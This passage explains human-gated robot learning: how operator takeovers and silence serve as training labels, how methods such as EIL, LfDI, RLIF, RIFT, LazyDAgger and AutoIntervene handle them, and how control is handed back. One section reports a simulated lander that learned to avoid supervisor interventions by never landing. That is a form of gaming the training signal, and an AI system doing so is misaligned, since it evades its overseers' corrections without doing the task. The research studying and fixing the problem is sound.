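HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL, but it kept weaving. The operator was told to take over for jerky steering as well as likely collisions, so the steering between takeovers was mostly smooth. EIL learned from those stretches, while HG-DAgger did not. Behavioural cloning steered more smoothly than either, but it never learned to avoid collisions.

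In simulation, EIL needed fewer human labels and fewer total steps than the other methods. But the simulated expert scored actions with the same features as the learner and took over at a fixed threshold, as EIL assumes. The human driver in the real test had also trained to intervene consistently.

The inconsistent expert that limited performance in the car-racing game labeled some bad states as good and some good states as bad. No single policy then fitted the labels best, and the result depended heavily on where training started. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice operator to cause similar problems.

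### How much the lack of a takeover tells

Implicit approval is reliable only if the operator would probably have stepped in had something been wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

P(bad | no takeover) = P(no takeover | bad) × P(bad) / P(no takeover)

Suppose an operator watches 1,000 short segments of robot control, of which 100 are bad. If the operator interrupts 80% of the bad segments and needlessly interrupts 5% of the 900 good ones, 20 bad segments and 855 good ones go uninterrupted. Of these 875 segments, 2.3% are bad.

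A tired operator might catch only 30% of the bad segments, missing 70, which make up 7.6% of the 925 segments without a takeover. The chance that a segment was bad was already only 10% before considering takeovers, so the algorithm learns very little when this operator does not take over.

The "bad" labels lose more accuracy. The attentive operator interrupts 125 segments, of which 80 (64%) are bad. The tired operator interrupts 75, of which only 30 (40%) are bad, so most of the segments that EIL would penalise are fine.

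The policy's quality also affects how often the "good enough" labels are correct. Suppose that in a late round only 2% of segments are bad and the operator still catches 30% of them. An untouched segment then has a 1.5% chance of being bad. Nearly all the labels are correct, but mainly because the policy has become good. An algorithm that labelled every segment good without consulting the operator would be right 98% of the time and would learn nothing about the remaining failures.

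Real operators' misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. Someone who can't see the far side of a gripper will miss every slip that happens there, and collecting more rollouts will not correct the labels. In the shape-placing experiment by Wang and colleagues, people also missed more of the unreliable robot's failures than of the reliable one's. If operators behave the same way in training, the lack of a takeover is the least reliable sign of good robot behavior in the early rounds, when the robot fails most often. A team could check this by having a second person review a random sample of segments without a takeover.

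### What trainers mean by silence

People who can express both approval and disapproval often use silence to mean disapproval. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats that appeared from different sides of a screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

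| Strategy | Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to a wrong move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Nothing | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Nothing | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Nothing | Nothing | 3 |

In more than half of the sessions, then, silence usually followed a mistake. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Among paid online workers, the balanced strategy was most common, but the punishment-focused one was still rare.

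Every operator in human-gated training is like the punishment-focused trainer, because operators can use a takeover only to object. This makes it safer to read silence as approval than it was with the dog, but it doesn't establish how strong the approval is. One participant let the dog's early mistakes pass because it was new to the task, then began punishing mistakes later. A similarly patient robot operator will leave many bad segments uncorrected in the first rounds.

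Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by two probabilities: μ₊ is the chance of silence after a move the trainer thinks is correct, and μ₋ is the chance of silence after one they think is wrong. The trainer also misjudges a move with probability ε. This gives

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

For a punishment-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 86% of correct moves and 14% of wrong ones, so it is about six times as likely after a correct move. For a reward-focused trainer, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence is about six times as likely after a wrong move.

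The researchers tested the cost of misreading silence with simulated trainers in a grid world, where the learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. These are the results for the punishment-focused trainer:

| How the learner read silence | Steps needed | Explicit responses from the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| As approval | 51 | 11 |
| Ignored it | 191 | 37 |
| Worked out its meaning during training | 76 | 15 |
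| As disapproval | Usually failed | – |

Ignoring silence, as HG-DAgger does, was slow but safe, while interpreting it as the opposite of what the trainer meant usually prevented learning. The third learner inferred the trainer's habits from moves whose correctness it already knew from explicit responses. The simulated trainers followed the model exactly, so the benefit with real people would probably be smaller. In the second volunteer study, the learner that inferred the trainer's strategy still learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for one that ignored silence.

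### When the takeover comes late

A late takeover leaves bad behaviour outside EIL's pre-takeover window. In the earlier example of a drifting vehicle, the operator took over at 1.2 metres, after 60 steps of drift. A 15-step window covers only the drift from 0.9 to 1.2 metres, so EIL labels the first 45 steps as good enough.

Widening the window to 60 steps fixes this case but mislabels steps in others. When the operator takes over after only 15 steps of drift, the wider window marks 45 steps of ordinary driving as bad.

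*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* proposes a method called Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), which avoids labelling individual steps as good or bad. It compares whole segments and asks the operator how much error they had tolerated before each takeover, on a scale from 1 to 4:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. The robot made a serious mistake. For example, it would have crashed within 10 steps, or it missed a clear chance to finish the task.
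3. The rollout was about to end in failure unless someone acted immediately.
4. The robot had already crashed, or the operator took over too late to prevent failure.

Let α be the tolerance that applies to a segment. LfDI treats segment i as worse than segment j only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Segment i ended in a takeover.
- Segment j did not.
- αᵢ ≥ αⱼ.

The reasoning is that a takeover means the accumulated error in segment i exceeded αᵢ, while no takeover means the error in segment j stayed at or below αⱼ. If αᵢ is at least as large as αⱼ, segment i must contain more error. If αᵢ is smaller, either segment could contain more error, so LfDI does not compare them. For example, the same operator might interrupt a slight wobble on a strict day and allow a much larger error on a lenient one.

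The method then trains a cost function c(s, a) so that the worse segment has the higher total cost. If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the totals for the two segments, the predicted probability that segment i is worse is

P(i worse than j) = exp(Cᵢ) / (exp(Cᵢ) + exp(Cⱼ))

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%, and training would widen the gap between the totals. Over many comparisons, actions that are common before takeovers and rare elsewhere should end up with high costs, without anyone having to choose the step where the trouble began.

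Comparisons alone did not work well, so Zhu, Meger and Dudek also add random noise to the human's actions and train the cost function to predict the size of the noise. The final policy is trained to imitate the human where the human acted and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere, including in the uninterrupted stretches.

The LfDI experiments used human operators in three simulated driving tasks. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

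| Method | Highway: distance travelled | Highway: ended early | Roundabout: ended early | Junction: ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, EIL drove fastest and every run ended early. Zhu, Meger and Dudek attribute this to late takeovers, which made EIL overestimate the value of risky driving. They had tried to account for the delays by labelling steps good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover. On the roundabout, EIL ended early less often than HG-DAgger, so misplaced approval is not always worse than no approval. But the highway result contradicts the suggestion by Spencer and colleagues that a poorly chosen window merely makes EIL perform like HG-DAgger.

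LfDI's lead was much smaller at the junction, where other cars often crashed and blocked the road. The methods ranked similarly on a simulated humanoid with a program as its operator. From 150 mostly late interventions, LfDI earned a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 2,433 for EIL.

Collecting the extra information takes operator time. In the highway task, the operator had to rate each of more than 2,200 interventions, which would take about three hours at five seconds per rating. The operator can do this after the session, but someone who took over late because they were distracted may not know how long the problem had lasted.

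Accurate ratings improved LfDI's results. When the researchers replaced them with the tolerance they had asked the operator to aim for, the share of drives that ended early rose from 34% to 58%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%. LfDI also learned from extra unsupervised runs, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those runs, 50% of its drives ended early.

### Takeovers as a penalty

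In RLIF, Luo and colleagues treat a takeover as an objection but don't treat the absence of one as approval. The robot's last step before a takeover earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to minimize these penalties. The operator's actions can also go into the data, but the policy doesn't have to imitate them.

RLIF needs no pre-takeover window because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action 50 steps before the penalised one has a value of about −0.61 if it makes the takeover inevitable. If the robot can still avoid the takeover through different later actions, the policy can learn those instead.

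RLIF helps when the operator's rescue is poor. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to brake late and hard, whereas RLIF would teach it to avoid situations that lead to a takeover.

The method assumes that takeovers are more likely after bad actions than after good ones. Its theory also assumes that the operator's own way of doing the task would not provoke a takeover. To test whether timing matters, the researchers compared simulated operators who took over in response to bad actions with others who took over at random. They also varied the operators' skill at the task. A score of 100 matches the performance of a good reference policy.

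| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
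| One-legged hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With a weak operator, RLIF far surpassed the operator's own ability when the takeovers were well timed. In the walking task, random timing reduced its score from 103 to 19. Timing made almost no difference in that task when the operator was strong, presumably because the operator's actions were useful in themselves.

Even the weak operators timed their takeovers with an accurate value function. When the researchers made that function less accurate, RLIF's performance fell. Real operators may not judge so precisely, and the findings of Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that they react to lost progress instead.

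RLIF also worked with a human operator. On a real robot arm, it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100% success after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A robot that receives only penalties for takeovers may learn to avoid them in ways unrelated to its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never stopped it, but it never landed either.

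The researchers represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies form a many-sided solid, and those with the fewest takeovers make up one of its faces. If the supervisor objects to every departure from the best policy, that face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding takeovers is enough to learn the task. The face is large and contains many useless policies if the supervisor objects to just one dangerous action. The larger the gap in task performance between the best and worst policies on the face, the less the robot can learn from the absence of takeovers.

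Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a policy that already knows something about the task, such as one cloned from demonstrations. It penalises takeovers and also penalises changes to that starting policy:

Reward at each step = −(takeover) − ω × KL(new policy, starting policy)

"Takeover" is 1 if the supervisor steps in and 0 otherwise. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and ω sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty now favors continued attempts to land, because the starting policy attempted to land.

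RIFT beat RLIF on the simulated lander and on two simulated walking and running robots. Its lead was largest when the supervisor rarely objected and the starting policy was good. It also performed well when takeovers came a fixed number of steps late, whereas RLIF got worse.

The starting policy has to supply information that the takeovers lack. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this by testing a starting policy trained only on the takeovers. It succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that rate.

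All of these experiments used simulated supervisors who could only stop the robot. A human operator may avoid some of these problems by stepping in when the robot stalls, as Meituan's operators do, because the robot is then penalized for hovering too. The original demonstrations in HG-DAgger's dataset serve a similar purpose to RIFT's starting policy, since they show the robot what to aim for.

### Methods that rely less on silence

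Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give uninterrupted steps no label. Their method, PVP, assigns high values to the human's actions and low values to the robot actions that the human overrode. It spreads these values to the unlabelled steps through temporal-difference learning. Because there is no task reward, the value of each unlabelled step moves towards the discounted value of the next step. If the next step has a value of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the unlabelled step's value moves towards 0.99.

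In PVP, an uninterrupted step gets a high value if it leads to situations where the policy acts as the human would. The researchers tested PVP with people on several control tasks, including driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A possible weakness is that a mistake just before a takeover can also get a high value, because a good human action follows it. Q-OIL uses two critics to avoid a similar problem.

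Two other systems directly use the robot's own actions. Sirius, introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany et al., 2022), imitates the robot's uninterrupted control but gives more weight to human corrections. It drops the steps just before each takeover. An error that the operator misses still enters the training data, but it counts for less than a correction.

π*0.6, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in 2025, relies on a separate estimate of progress. A value network learns from successful and failed episodes to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The training process uses these predictions to mark the robot's actions as better or worse than expected, and it always marks human corrections as good. A slow, unproductive stretch can therefore count against the policy even if the operator let it pass. This reduces the reliance on an attentive operator, but an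 inaccurate value network could mislabel behaviour that the operator was right to leave alone.

### Silence and satisfaction

None of the researchers in these experiments asked operators whether they were happy with the behaviour they left alone. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) did, in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a study of 43 regular users of driver-assistance systems. Participants sat in a moving simulator while an automatic system controlled the car's speed on a winding 4.5-kilometre road. They could override it with the pedals or change its target speed.

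The adaptive version of the system changed its speed only where the driver had intervened, and treated its speed elsewhere as acceptable. After a pedal intervention, it started the change up to three seconds earlier to allow for the driver's reaction time. It then averaged its own speed with the driver's, because people tend to overcorrect.

If the system drives at 80 kilometres per hour and the driver accelerates to 90, the next drive will be at roughly 85. Another correction to 90 would raise it to 87.5. A driver who doesn't mind a difference of 2.5 will then stop correcting it, which means that the speed is close enough, even though they would still prefer 90.

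| Measure | Standard system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 54.68% | 22.97% |
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |

Interventions fell by more than half while satisfaction rose, which supports treating a lack of intervention as a rough sign of approval. But interventions fell partly because the standard system did not save changes to the target speed, so drivers had to repeat them on every drive. The adaptive system kept each change, and the researchers did not count it again. Everyone also tried the standard system first, so familiarity with the route and the simulator may have contributed to the drop.

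Someone can stop correcting a system and still be uneasy about it. Forty participants preferred the adaptive system's speed, but only 34 rated the system as a whole higher, and six rated it lower. Several drivers said they liked its speed but disliked getting no explanation when it departed from the displayed limit.

The system also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo what it had learned. Schwager and colleagues recommend changing the speed only where a driver intervenes consistently over several trips. Their earlier research found that drivers often correct the speed on the same few bends and leave it alone on similar ones, so a lack of correction on one bend may not be a guide to the next.

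## Handing control back to the robot

Control switches twice in every intervention, once when the operator takes over and once when they let go. HG-DAgger's equations treat both switches as instantaneous. On a physical robot, a sudden change of command can shake an object out of the gripper. After the handback, the robot may also resume a plan the policy computed before the operator moved anything. The operator chooses when to let go, and that choice affects how much of the intervention is worth learning from.

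### Command jumps at takeover

Many teleoperation systems make the robot's hand copy the pose of the operator's hand. This works well if the operator is in control from the start. In human-gated training, however, the operator may be watching with relaxed hands while the robot grips a drill. If the operator then takes over and the software switches straight to their pose, the robot's hand opens and drops the drill.

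In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li and colleagues measured these jumps on a robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. The operators wore motion-tracking gloves and triggered takeovers with a foot pedal. The robot held either a drill or a bread clip, and the operator took over three times in each of 10 trials per task and method. The size of a jump was the Euclidean distance between the hand's joint commands just before and just after the switch.

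With direct switching, the average jump was 0.0438 for the bread clip and 0.0275 for the drill. The robot often dropped the tool or let go of the drill's trigger. The jump was larger for the clip because the robot held it with an open hand, which increased the mismatch with the operator's hand.

The researchers' remedy is to copy only the changes in the operator's pose. If v is the vector from the wrist to a fingertip and t₀ is the moment of takeover, the software looks for joint angles that satisfy, as closely as possible,

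v_robot(t) − v_robot(t₀) = v_human(t) − v_human(t₀)

If the operator keeps still after taking over, the robot's hand stays still too. Other terms in the calculation keep the fingers from colliding and help them close properly when pinching. The average jump fell to 0.000068 for the clip and 0.000265 for the drill, reductions of 99.8% and 99.0%. The robot kept a stable grasp in nearly all of these trials.

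The drawback is that the operator's hand and the robot's hand no longer have the same pose. In a separate test that began with the operator already in control, people successfully pressed the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials with relative copying and in all 10 with direct copying. Relative copying was better for picking up small parts, with one failed grasp over 10 trials and an average time of 42.8 seconds, compared with eight failed grasps and 52.9 seconds for direct copying.

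Other systems use the same principle for arms. In RaC, Hu and colleagues put a "clutch" on a virtual-reality controller. When the operator presses a side button, the robot starts following the controller's movements, wherever the controller is. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) gives the operator control only once their arm and hand poses match the robot's commands to within fixed tolerances. This protects the grasp, but lining up the poses takes time that an operator may not have.

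A sudden switch can also spoil the training data. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that the switch disturbs a robot that is pressing against something, so the recording may contain movements the operator never intended. They keep the policy running while a person pushes on a handle attached to the arm, and record the push as an adjustment to the policy's action.

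They compared these adjustments with full takeovers by training the same kind of correction policy on 50 episodes of each. The policy trained on adjustments succeeded 45 percentage points more often at flipping books upright and 30 points more often at fitting a belt onto pulleys. Each condition had 20 trials, so these gaps amount to nine and six successes. Smoothness may be only part of the reason, because people also tend to make smaller corrections when pushing against a running policy than when they have full control.

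### Outdated plans at handback

Handing control back also causes a problem when the policy predicts actions in chunks. Suppose an operator takes over partway through a chunk and moves the arm 20 centimetres to the left. The unused actions in that chunk are still targets near the arm's old position. If the robot resumes them at handback, the arm will swing back towards the position the operator was correcting.

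Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, describe a full switching sequence that avoids this. The operator holds a "leader" arm, a small motorised copy of the robot's arm. For a single Franka arm, the sequence is:

1. While the policy is in control, motors move the leader arm to match the policy's targets, so the operator's arm and the robot's are already aligned.
2. The operator touches the grip, and a sensor detects the contact. The robot starts following the operator at once, and the software discards the rest of the policy's plan. The leader's motors stop tracking the policy and only help to support the arm's weight.
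3. The operator makes the correction and lets go. They keep control for another 0.5 seconds, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't hand control back by accident.
4. The software discards any pending plan again and requests a new one based on what the cameras show now.
5. The robot holds its position until the new plan arrives.
6. The leader's motors first hold the leader where it is, then begin to follow the new plan.

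The policy for this arm bases each prediction on two consecutive observations, so the software also clears the stored observations at takeover. Otherwise the policy could receive one image from before the correction and one from after it, as if the arm had moved between those two positions in a thirtieth of a second.

Ai and colleagues use a slightly different sequence for a wheeled robot with two arms. Touching either grip gives the operator control of the arms, grippers, torso and wheels together, so the policy can't drive the base away while the operator is correcting an arm. The release delay is 0.3 seconds. At takeover, commands shift from the policy's to the operator's over two seconds. This prevents a jump, but half a second after the touch the command is still three-quarters the policy's, which is a disadvantage if the robot is about to hit something.

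If the touch sensor disconnects or sends no new data for half a second, the software treats the grip as released. A loose cable could therefore return control to the policy in the middle of a correction, unless the operator is also using another control.

Ai and colleagues used the system to train policies for eight tasks, two of them in simulation, with four rounds of HG-DAgger of 25 episodes each. The average success rate rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, compared with 58.3% after adding 100 ordinary demonstrations. They did not test the switching sequence separately, so these results don't show how much the careful handbacks contributed.

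A handback can also leave mislabelled actions in the training data. For I3L's single-arm policies, a training sample must begin under human control but can continue past the handback. If a 16-action sample begins four steps before the handback, it contains four human actions and 12 of the policy's own, and the next policy learns to imitate all of them. Meituan's recipe avoids this by accepting only samples from within a single stretch of human control.

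### Choosing when to let go

An operator who hands back control too soon leaves the policy in a state it can't handle, so the robot fails again and the operator has to retake control. Handing back control too late wastes the operator's effort and fills the dataset with behaviour the policy can already perform. For example, if an operator spends 4 seconds freeing a jammed peg and another 8 carrying it to a box, which the robot already does reliably, two-thirds of the recorded actions add little to the policy's training.

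This problem is much like that of taking over before the difficult part of a task, but the operator has less information. They can watch the robot make its mistake before they take over, but they see only the results of their own control before they hand it back. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that the operator must guess what the robot will do next.

Setting conditions for the handback can reduce the guesswork. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a vision-language model that supervises a robot policy and can take control from it. Before returning control, the model moves the robot until the target is visible and within reach, keeping hold of any object already in the gripper. It then repeats the instruction for the current step and soon checks whether the policy is making progress. A human operator could follow the same routine.

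### LazyDAgger's separate thresholds

LazyDAgger was an early attempt to automate the handback. It modifies SafeDAgger, a robot-gated algorithm from 2017. Both train a classifier to predict whether the policy's action in the current state would differ from the supervisor's by more than a threshold, β_H. SafeDAgger calls the supervisor when the classifier predicts a large difference and returns control as soon as the prediction changes. When the difference is close to the threshold, control can switch every action or two.

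In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues changed SafeDAgger's handback in two ways. While the supervisor is in control, the algorithm compares the policy's proposed actions with the supervisor's actual ones, so it no longer needs the classifier's prediction. It also returns control only when the difference falls below a second threshold, β_R, which is lower than the takeover threshold, β_H. Suppose β_H is 0.10 and β_R is 0.01. If the difference rises to 0.12 and then falls to 0.06, an accurate SafeDAgger classifier would return control, while LazyDAgger would leave the supervisor in charge until the difference was below 0.01. The gap between the thresholds reduces switching, much as a similar gap in a thermostat keeps a heater from turning on and off every few seconds.

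The aim was to reduce the total burden on the supervisor, which Hoque and colleagues define as

Burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of supervisor actions)

Here L is the time it takes to switch control, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches, for a total of 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each involve four switches, for a total of 4L + 20. If L is 5, the totals are 120 and 40.

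LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots, with trained policies as supervisors. Its learned policies performed as well or better. β_R was a tenth of β_H for two of the robots and half of it for the third. LazyDAgger also added random noise to the supervisor's actions to produce more varied data, so the thresholds don't account for all of the policy improvement.

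Longer interventions can require more work from the supervisor. LazyDAgger had the lower total burden on one robot regardless of how long a switch took. On the other two, its burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions for one robot and 7.6 for the other. A supervisor who is already watching with a hand on the controls may switch faster than that, but one who has to walk over from another job will not.

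The researchers also tested the switching rules on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a piece of cloth with a human supervisor. The policy did not learn during these trials.

| Switching rule | Successes in 10 trials | Switches | Supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

SafeDAgger kept returning control before the supervisor had finished the difficult part, and half of its trials ran out of the 15 permitted actions. LazyDAgger succeeded six more times with only nine more supervisor actions in total.

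In LazyDAgger's cloth experiments, β_R was equal to β_H, so the improvement did not come from a gap between the thresholds. It more likely came from comparing real actions at handback instead of relying on the classifier. The evidence that a gap helps comes from the simulations.

Comparing actions has a weakness too, because two competent controllers can act differently in the same state. An operator may lift the gripper before another attempt when the policy would close it. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) adapted LazyDAgger's rule to a two-armed robot opening a box that they had moved by 5 centimetres. The rule caught only 40% of the failures and never returned control to the policy, because the operator's and policy's actions differed throughout the recovery.

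### AutoIntervene's test for a safe return

Tang and Zhi's own system ignores whether the operator and the policy agree. It returns control when the scene looks familiar and the policy proposes an action that suits it, judging both by the data used to train the policy. The test works as follows:

1. Before the rollout, the software builds a memory from the training data. For each moment, it stores a numerical summary of the camera images and the next 40 recorded actions.
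2. While the operator is in control, the policy continues to predict actions, but the robot doesn't execute them.
3. The software finds the 16 stored moments that look most like the present one. It scores each moment by its worst-matching camera, so a good match from above can't hide a poor match at the wrist.
4. For each arm, it compares the policy's proposed actions with the recorded ones and averages the three closest matches. It then uses the score of the arm that matches worse.
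5. Control returns to the policy when both the images and the actions match well enough in two consecutive checks. The software makes 30 checks per second.

After a correction, the software searches the recordings of the whole task, because the operator may have completed a stage while in control. When the policy is in control, the software searches only the parts of the recordings that correspond to the current stage, because a half-folded towel, for example, may look the same at two points in a task that require different actions.

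To define "well enough", Tang and Zhi score six demonstrations kept out of the training data. For a handback, the images and the actions must each match better than in the worst 30% of those demonstrated moments. For a takeover, the cut-off is the worst 5%. A state good enough for the policy to keep control may therefore not be good enough for it to regain control. This is the same principle as LazyDAgger's gap, with the thresholds set from data.

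In the box-opening test, AutoIntervene made every takeover and handback correctly in 10 trials with the moved box, and it never interrupted 10 normal trials. Without the action check, only 56% of its handbacks were valid. The scene could look right again before the policy was ready to act correctly. An operator who judges a handback by how the scene looks could make the same mistake.

Tang and Zhi then compared AutoIntervene with an operator who chose both switches by hand. Each method kept the corrections from five successful rollouts per task in each of two rounds. The table gives the success rate of the final policies in 25 unassisted trials and the total time the operator spent in control.

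| Task | Success, manual | Success, automatic | Control time, manual | Control time, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 56% | 72% | 287 s | 127 s |
| Passing a potato between hands | 80% | 76% | 74 s | 50 s |
| Folding a towel | 100% | 96% | 145 s | 140 s |
| Bagging a towel | 36% | 60% | 267 s | 171 s |
| Packing a lidded box | 92% | 100% | 247 s | 130 s |
| Sorting wooden plants | 56% | 72% | 157 s | 129 s |
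| Packing a towel in a box | 60% | 84% | 83 s | 112 s |
| Average | 68.6% | 80.0% | 180 s | 123 s |

The original policies had an average success rate of 30.9%. Adding ten full demonstrations per task raised this to 56.0% but took about 465 seconds of recording, so both kinds of correction were a better use of the operator's time. Automatic switching beat manual switching on five tasks with 32% less control time. Manual switching did better on two tasks, by one success in 25.

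Tang and Zhi attribute the longer manual segments to the operator's judgement and the timing of the button press. The operator may keep control after the robot has recovered, so the recording continues into states the policy already handles, and training on this extra data dilutes the correction.

Shorter tails are a plausible explanation for the better data, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. AutoIntervene also chose when to take over, so its data could be better because the corrections started at better moments. On the towel-packing task, the automatic interventions took longer in total than the manual ones and still produced the better policy, which is hard to attribute to shorter tails. A direct test would let the operator make every takeover and change only the handback rule.

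### Recovering first and ending the episode

RaC avoids the handback altogether during data collection. Hu and colleagues give their operators two rules:

- **Recover, then correct.** The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state and then completes the current step of the task.
- **Stop after the intervention.** The episode ends when the operator finishes the correction, even if later steps remain.

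The dataset includes only the human-controlled steps of an interrupted episode, but it includes the entire rollout if the policy completes the task unaided.

"Familiar" means similar to what appears in the original demonstrations. If the operator takes over at step t, a recovery segment ends in a state like those the demonstrations pass through up to step t, and a correction segment ends in a state like those they reach after step t. To help operators find familiar positions, the software overlays a map on the camera view showing where the grippers spent their time in the demonstrations.

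Suppose a robot misses a shirt's collar while inserting a hanger. An operator following HG-DAgger might twist the hanger into the collar from its awkward position. Under RaC, the operator pulls the hanger back above the shirt and then inserts it normally. Pulling back undoes some progress, but it should be easier to learn than twisting because many positions above the shirt are acceptable, while few paths lead into the collar. The normal insertion also adds training data from a position the policy will often reach.

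A policy that can recover also gets more than one attempt. If attempts are independent, each succeeds 60% of the time, and every recovery works, the chance of failing three times in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Real attempts are less independent, since a policy that misjudges the collar once may misjudge it the same way again.

Operators rarely provide this mixture without instructions. In a simulated two-arm assembly task, Hu and colleagues sorted the frames from four rounds of interventions into recovery and correction. The ratio of recovery to correction stayed between about 1:1 and 1:2 with the first rule, but fell from 1:3 to 1:10 without it.

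The second rule addresses a less obvious problem, which is that the robot's situation after a handback is partly the operator's work. If the operator has inserted the hanger into the right side of the collar, the policy begins the left side with a well-placed shirt. On its own, it might have reached that point with the shirt twisted. Corrections on the left side may therefore apply to a situation that the policy seldom produces. Hu and colleagues expect such data to help less than the same amount of data on earlier steps, though they do not consider it harmful in itself.

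They tested this in the simulation by dropping the first rule and comparing episodes that ended after the intervention with episodes that continued, as in HG-DAgger. Success improved faster with more data when episodes ended there. The result supports the second rule for ordinary corrections on one task, but it doesn't show how much the rule adds when operators also recover first.

On three real tasks, the full method consistently outperformed HG-DAgger. Its shirt-hanging policy succeeded in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data. An earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot setup.

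Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often. This does not prove that the recoveries caused the higher success rate, because other skills improved over the same rounds. Recovery also takes time, and in the simulation RaC's successful rollouts tended to be longer than those of the other methods.

The first rule works only when the operator can undo the mistake, for example by moving a hanger back above the shirt. It doesn't work for spilled water, which the operator can't put back in the cup.

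The most direct drawback of ending the episode is that later steps receive fewer corrections at first. If the policy completes each of the first four steps of a five-step task without help 70% of the time, it reaches the fifth step unaided in 24% of episodes (0.7⁴). The operator can correct the fifth step only in those episodes. That share rises to 66% once the policy completes each step 90% of the time. RaC therefore depends on repeated rounds, and its real-world tasks took six to ten.

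Ending a rollout early also means someone has to reset the scene, which can take longer than the correction itself when the task involves cloth or several objects. Continuing the rollout can yield more than one correction per reset, as in an AutoIntervene rollout that contained two separate interventions.

The operator also never finds out whether the policy could have carried on from the corrected state. AutoIntervene and Meituan's recipe both keep only the corrections from successful episodes, but the team can't do this without a final outcome. A correction that leaves an object slightly out of place and causes a failure two steps later would stay in the dataset.

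Continuing an episode after a handback can work well. In I3L, operators returned control to the policy and let the episode continue, and the final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task, including one with six steps. The results also give some support to the concern about which states end up in the data. On the two simulated tasks, collecting corrections over four rounds, with an updated policy each time, gave success rates 3.6 and 10 percentage points higher than collecting the same number of episodes with the original policy. Updating the policy between rounds brings the later steps closer to the states the policy will reach alone, even if the operator sometimes helps it reach them.

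## How the operator's judgement of risk selects the training data

HG-DAgger learns from the corrections the operator chooses to make. An operator who worries about collisions will produce many examples of steering around obstacles and few of fixing a crooked grasp, even if crooked grasps cause more failures. The dataset therefore reflects the operator's judgement of risk as well as the policy's mistakes.

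### Two filters on the data

The operator filters the data twice. They choose which states get a label, because HG-DAgger records actions only while they have control. Their takeovers also change which states the robot reaches afterwards. One formula covers both effects:

p(s) = d(s) · g(s) / Z

Here p(s) is the share of labels that come from state s, and d(s) is how often the robot visits s when the policy and the operator share control. The gate g(s) is now the probability that the operator has control in s, because people don't always react the same way. Z is the fraction of time steps under human control.

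Suppose a robot spends 2% of its time lining up a plug with a socket, and the operator has control for 60% of that time but only 15% of the time overall. Lining up the plug then supplies 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 8% of the labels, four times its share of the robot's time.

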